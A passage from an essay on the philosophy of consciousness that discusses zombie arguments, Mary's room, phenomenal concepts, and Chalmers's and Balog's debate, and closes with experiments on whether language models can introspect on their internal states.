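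Papineau thinks this leaves most materialists in a comfortable position. If the hard problem consists of dualist intuitions, they can say the intuitions are false. If it consists of a failure of deduction, they can accept the failure and deny that it shows that experience is a separate thing.

In the argument about qualia, limited access explains why introspection never corrects the belief that mind and brain are two things, but not why people hold that belief in the first place. In a 2002 book, Papineau proposed that we think about an experience by using the experience itself, or an imagined copy of it, much as a writer refers to a word by putting it in quotation marks. The thought has the form "the experience: —", with the experience filling the gap. A thought about neurons contains neither the experience nor a copy of it, so it can seem to leave the feeling out, although it may be about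 the same thing.

Chalmers doubts that people make such a simple mistake. He borrows an example from the philosopher Pär Sundström, who notes that the phrase "my brother's least favourite state" contains no sample of pain either, yet nobody has trouble believing that pain is the state it describes. Papineau is now open to several explanations of the intuition and leaves the choice between them to psychologists.

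### Zombies

The idea of a *zombie*, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, is older than the name. *Zapping the Zombies* quotes G. F. Stout, who remarked in 1931 that if experience had no effects, human bodies could have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism without anyone ever having experienced anything.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, uses P for the complete physical truth about the universe and Q for a truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. The argument from zombies then runs as follows:

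1. P without Q is conceivable, in that no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction in it.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P without Q is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that anyone is conscious, and physicalism is false.

The argument requires only that zombies be possible in the way that a universe with different laws of nature is possible. Its defenders do not think that zombies exist, or that the actual laws of nature would allow them.

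Sloman and Chrisley reject the first premise. They hold that the idea of a complete duplicate without experience is incoherent, because a duplicate of the woman looking at the tomato would run the same virtual machine, including the states they define as qualia. Claiming to imagine the duplicate without qualia is like claiming to imagine an exact copy of a working spreadsheet that has no totals.

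A defender of zombies will dispute the definition of qualia. She can agree that the duplicate has qualia in Sloman and Chrisley's sense, but say that she meant what seeing the tomato is like. Sloman and Chrisley's own theory gives her some support. Her concept of *this*, the way the tomato looks to her, is architecture-driven, so it includes nothing about virtual machines. She could therefore examine the concept for as long as she liked without finding a contradiction in the idea of a creature that had the virtual machine but lacked *this*.

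They could answer that such a concept applies only to its owner's states, so "my duplicate lacks *this*" makes no sense. But the defender can make her argument without a duplicate, by supposing that she herself might have had no experience while being physically just as she is. She then applies the concept only to her own case.

Sloman and Chrisley would have a stronger case if they attacked the second premise. People once found it conceivable that heat was a fluid, but that does not show that heat could have been anything other than molecular motion. Many materialists say the same about experience and the brain. Their opponents reply that a person who imagines heat without molecular motion may really be imagining something else that *feels* hot, which is possible. This explanation doesn't work for pain, they argue, because whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. Materialists therefore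 need to explain what makes thoughts about experience unusual.

### Mary and phenomenal concepts

Materialists need the same account for Jackson's Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but seems to learn something new when she leaves her black-and-white room. Their usual reply is that she learns an old fact in a new way. Before she leaves, she can think about the experience of red only in her textbooks' terms. Afterwards, she can also think about it with a *phenomenal concept*, the kind people use when they attend to an experience and think about what it is like. Similarly, a traveller with a timetable may know everything about the 8.15 to Leeds without knowing that she is sitting on it.

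The reply is easy to abuse. Aydede and Güzeldere, in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, complain that materialists have tended to give phenomenal concepts whatever features would block the argument, such as being simple and unanalysable, without saying where these features come from. They try to derive them from a general theory of how minds get concepts from the senses, based on the work of Fred Dretske. In Dretske's theory, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if

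P(*s* is F | *r*) = 1,

where the probability would have been less than 1 without the signal.

A doorbell shows how one signal can carry two pieces of information. If the bell rings only when current flows, and current flows only when someone presses the button, the ring carries information about both the visitor and the current. A woman waiting for a parcel uses it to find out about the visitor, while an electrician testing the wiring uses it to find out about the current.

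Aydede and Güzeldere argue that concepts like *red* have a double content of this kind. When the woman looks at the tomato, the structure in her mind that she uses to classify it as red carries information about both the tomato and the brain state that realises her experience. She can use this structure as a *sensory concept*, to think about the tomato, or as a *phenomenal concept*, to think about her experience. On this account she does not need an inner eye to introspect. That would also explain why Harman, looking for his experience of a tree, seemed to find only the tree.

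Mary has never been in the brain state, so she cannot have formed the structure. When she leaves the room, she acquires a second way of thinking about a state that her textbooks had already described. The new concept does not show her that the state is neural, just as a person can learn from a doorbell that she has a visitor while knowing nothing about electricity. This is close to premise 3, that introspection does not give access to mechanisms, but it applies to the concepts people use to think about their experience.

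Dretske's standard is demanding because it requires certainty. If a crossed wire sometimes rings the doorbell when nobody is there, a ring no longer makes it certain that there is a visitor. Likewise, a white plate under a red lamp can look like a red plate. Either the theory must be limited to normal conditions, or the structure carries more reliable information about the brain than about the plate.

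The sorting machine described earlier would be in Mary's position if it had only ever seen grey and its engineer loaded a complete description of its design into its memory. The description would not create a new category, because only readings from the visual system can move the centres of the machine's categories. When the machine first saw a tomato, those readings would change, and after enough new readings it could recognise a state it could previously only describe. Sloman and Chrisley's architecture-driven concepts would then be phenomenal concepts, and an engineer could explain them completely.

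### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers disputes that completeness. Let C be whatever a given proposal says is special about our phenomenal concepts, and let E be our *epistemic situation*, meaning which of our beliefs about experience are true and how well justified they are. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of zombies that lack C.

- If we can, then the physical facts do not explain C. The materialist has moved the explanatory gap from experience to concepts of experience and has not made it any smaller.
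- If we cannot, then zombies have C as well. But they do not share our epistemic situation, so C does not explain it.

The argument for the second half depends on Zombie Mary, who leaves a room identical to Mary's and sees an identical tomato. She gains the ability to group red things together, and she may also learn that she is in *this* state now. But Chalmers thinks she does not learn what it is like to see red, since for her it is not like anything. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in some sense that goes beyond what their states do. The zombie who denies this seems to be right, but Chalmers thinks the same denial would be wrong in our world.

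The sorting machine clearly explains only what we say about experience. Any physical copy of it would form the same categories, so Chalmers would say that its discovery is little more than "that state is that state". The double content in Aydede and Güzeldere's theory also seems to explain only what we say, since it consists of correlations that a zombie's brain would share.

Katalin Balog has suggested that zombies share our situation, because their word "consciousness" refers to a brain state that they have. Chalmers finds this implausible, and it does conflict with the intuition that zombies have no inner experience. But that is the kind of intuition the materialist is trying to explain, so it cannot settle the argument by itself.

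Balog, in *Disillusioned*, replies instead that the dilemma ignores how we describe phenomenal concepts. They have a physical explanation when we describe them in physical terms, but not when we describe them as acquainting us with our experience. The missing explanation is just the original explanatory gap again, and a physicalist thinks both descriptions apply to the same thing. Chalmers answers that a materialist who says this needs some other reason to believe it, and so is no longer using phenomenal concepts to defend materialism. That seems correct. The appeal to phenomenal concepts shows how physicalism could be true even though Mary seems to learn something, but it gives people who doubt physicalism little reason to change their minds.

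The dilemma does not damage the account of why people *judge* experience to be private or inexplicable. By hypothesis, zombies say exactly what we say, so whatever explains their words could explain ours. Chalmers himself points out that someone working on the meta-problem has to explain only why people have these intuitions, not what would make the intuitions correct. But he denies that the same explanation accounts for our *knowledge* of experience.

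### Can the explanation leave experience out?

Balog thinks that even the judgements cannot be fully explained in topic-neutral terms. She imagines someone who loves carnations but detests bright red ones. Offered a red one, he says, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The sentence does not mention colour, but an explanation of why he said it that ignored colour would wrongly predict that he would refuse pink carnations too.

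As a parallel case, Balog imagines people she calls *yogis*, who can refer directly to some of their own brain states just by being in them, although being in them does not feel like anything. Like our concepts of experience, the yogis' concepts of these states are direct, reveal nothing about mechanisms and are independent of what they know about physics. Yet the yogis are not puzzled by these states, and readily admit that they have no idea what the states are. Balog concludes that an explanation of our puzzlement has to mention experience, or our acquaintance with it, because otherwise it would predict that the yogis are puzzled too.

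This is a good objection to any theory that relies on hidden mechanisms and direct access alone. It resembles Chalmers's point that we have direct access to our beliefs but not to their mechanisms, yet beliefs are not mysterious. It is less convincing as a proof that *no* topic-neutral explanation could work. The yogis say different things from us, so unless something non-physical causes their speech, their brains must differ from ours in some relevant way. A better theory might describe that difference without mentioning experience. Balog grants that neuroscience could in principle explain the brain events that go with our judgements, but denies that this would explain the judgements as judgements, for the same reason that describing neurons does not explain pain.

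If she is right, the debunking argument fails at its first premise, because any full explanation of our beliefs about experience would depend on experience. The narrower conclusion could still hold. The man's dislike of red carnations depends on their being red, but he may be wrong about what about them upsets him.

### Knowing which sense you are using

In *Access and Qualia* (2000), Andy Clark argues that, given certain facts about what an agent has access to, it is impossible to conceive that the agent has no experience. (He is not the Thomas Clark who wrote about the blue of a mouse pad.) Everyone discussed so far has treated access to a state and experience of it as separable, at least in thought.

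Suppose that someone sniffs two cups of tea and can tell that they smell different. She has no access to how she does it and cannot say what the difference consists in. But she knows, without working it out, that she is telling them apart by smell and not by sight, whereas a patient with blindsight does not know that he is seeing anything. On Clark's view, a creature with her kind of access would have to represent its state as having a quality, and we cannot imagine all this being true of her while the tea smells like nothing to her.

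Sloman and Chrisley use access to the result of a process, without access to the process itself, to explain why an agent would *believe* that its states had indescribable qualities. If Clark is right, the same condition would guarantee that the agent had experiences, and the argument about qualia would explain much more than what we say about experience.

Chalmers's main criticism extends his point about beliefs. The woman also knows straight away that she *believes* it will rain, rather than merely hoping so. It is not clear why knowing which sense she is using should make such a difference when knowing which attitude she has makes so little. A second difficulty is that anyone who can conceive of zombies can probably conceive of one that knows it is using its nose, if knowing this means only that it can say so and act on it. If knowing means more than that, the explanation may already assume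 the experience it is supposed to explain.

Erik Myin and Kevin O'Regan accept Clark's general approach but think he relies too narrowly on a perceiver's access to which sense she is using. In *Perceptual consciousness, access to modality and skill theories*, they argue that her skills give her access to perceptual properties in general. They draw on the *sensorimotor* theory of vision, which holds that seeing involves a practical grasp of how sensory input changes as one moves. When the woman shuts her eyes, the tomato disappears, but the smell of the tea stays. This might help answer Chalmers's objection, since shutting her eyes does not change her belief about the rain. But zombies would have the same skills, so it does not help with them.

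### Machines that talk about qualia

Sloman and Chrisley predict that robots with the right design, including a layer that monitors and sorts their own perceptual states, would come to talk about qualia much as philosophers do. Chalmers argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and be puzzled by the fact. Such talk would confirm these predictions only if it came from the machine's access to its own states. Language models learned to talk about the redness of red from human writing, so what they say does not confirm them. Passing this test would not show that a robot was conscious, either. Chalmers notes that the 2017 program reproduces some features of human reports, although most people would deny that anything so simple has experiences.

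Researchers can avoid the problem of imitation by comparing a model's reports with internal states they have measured or created. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to a Claude model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, detected and named the concept on about a fifth of trials in the best conditions. Another Anthropic study from that year traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Limited access to a state and a false account of the process fit premises 2 and 3 quite well. But Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, also in 2025, trained models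 to give randomly chosen weights to the features of things like flats and holidays. The models could report these weights with some accuracy, so the processes behind a model's choices are not always hidden from it.
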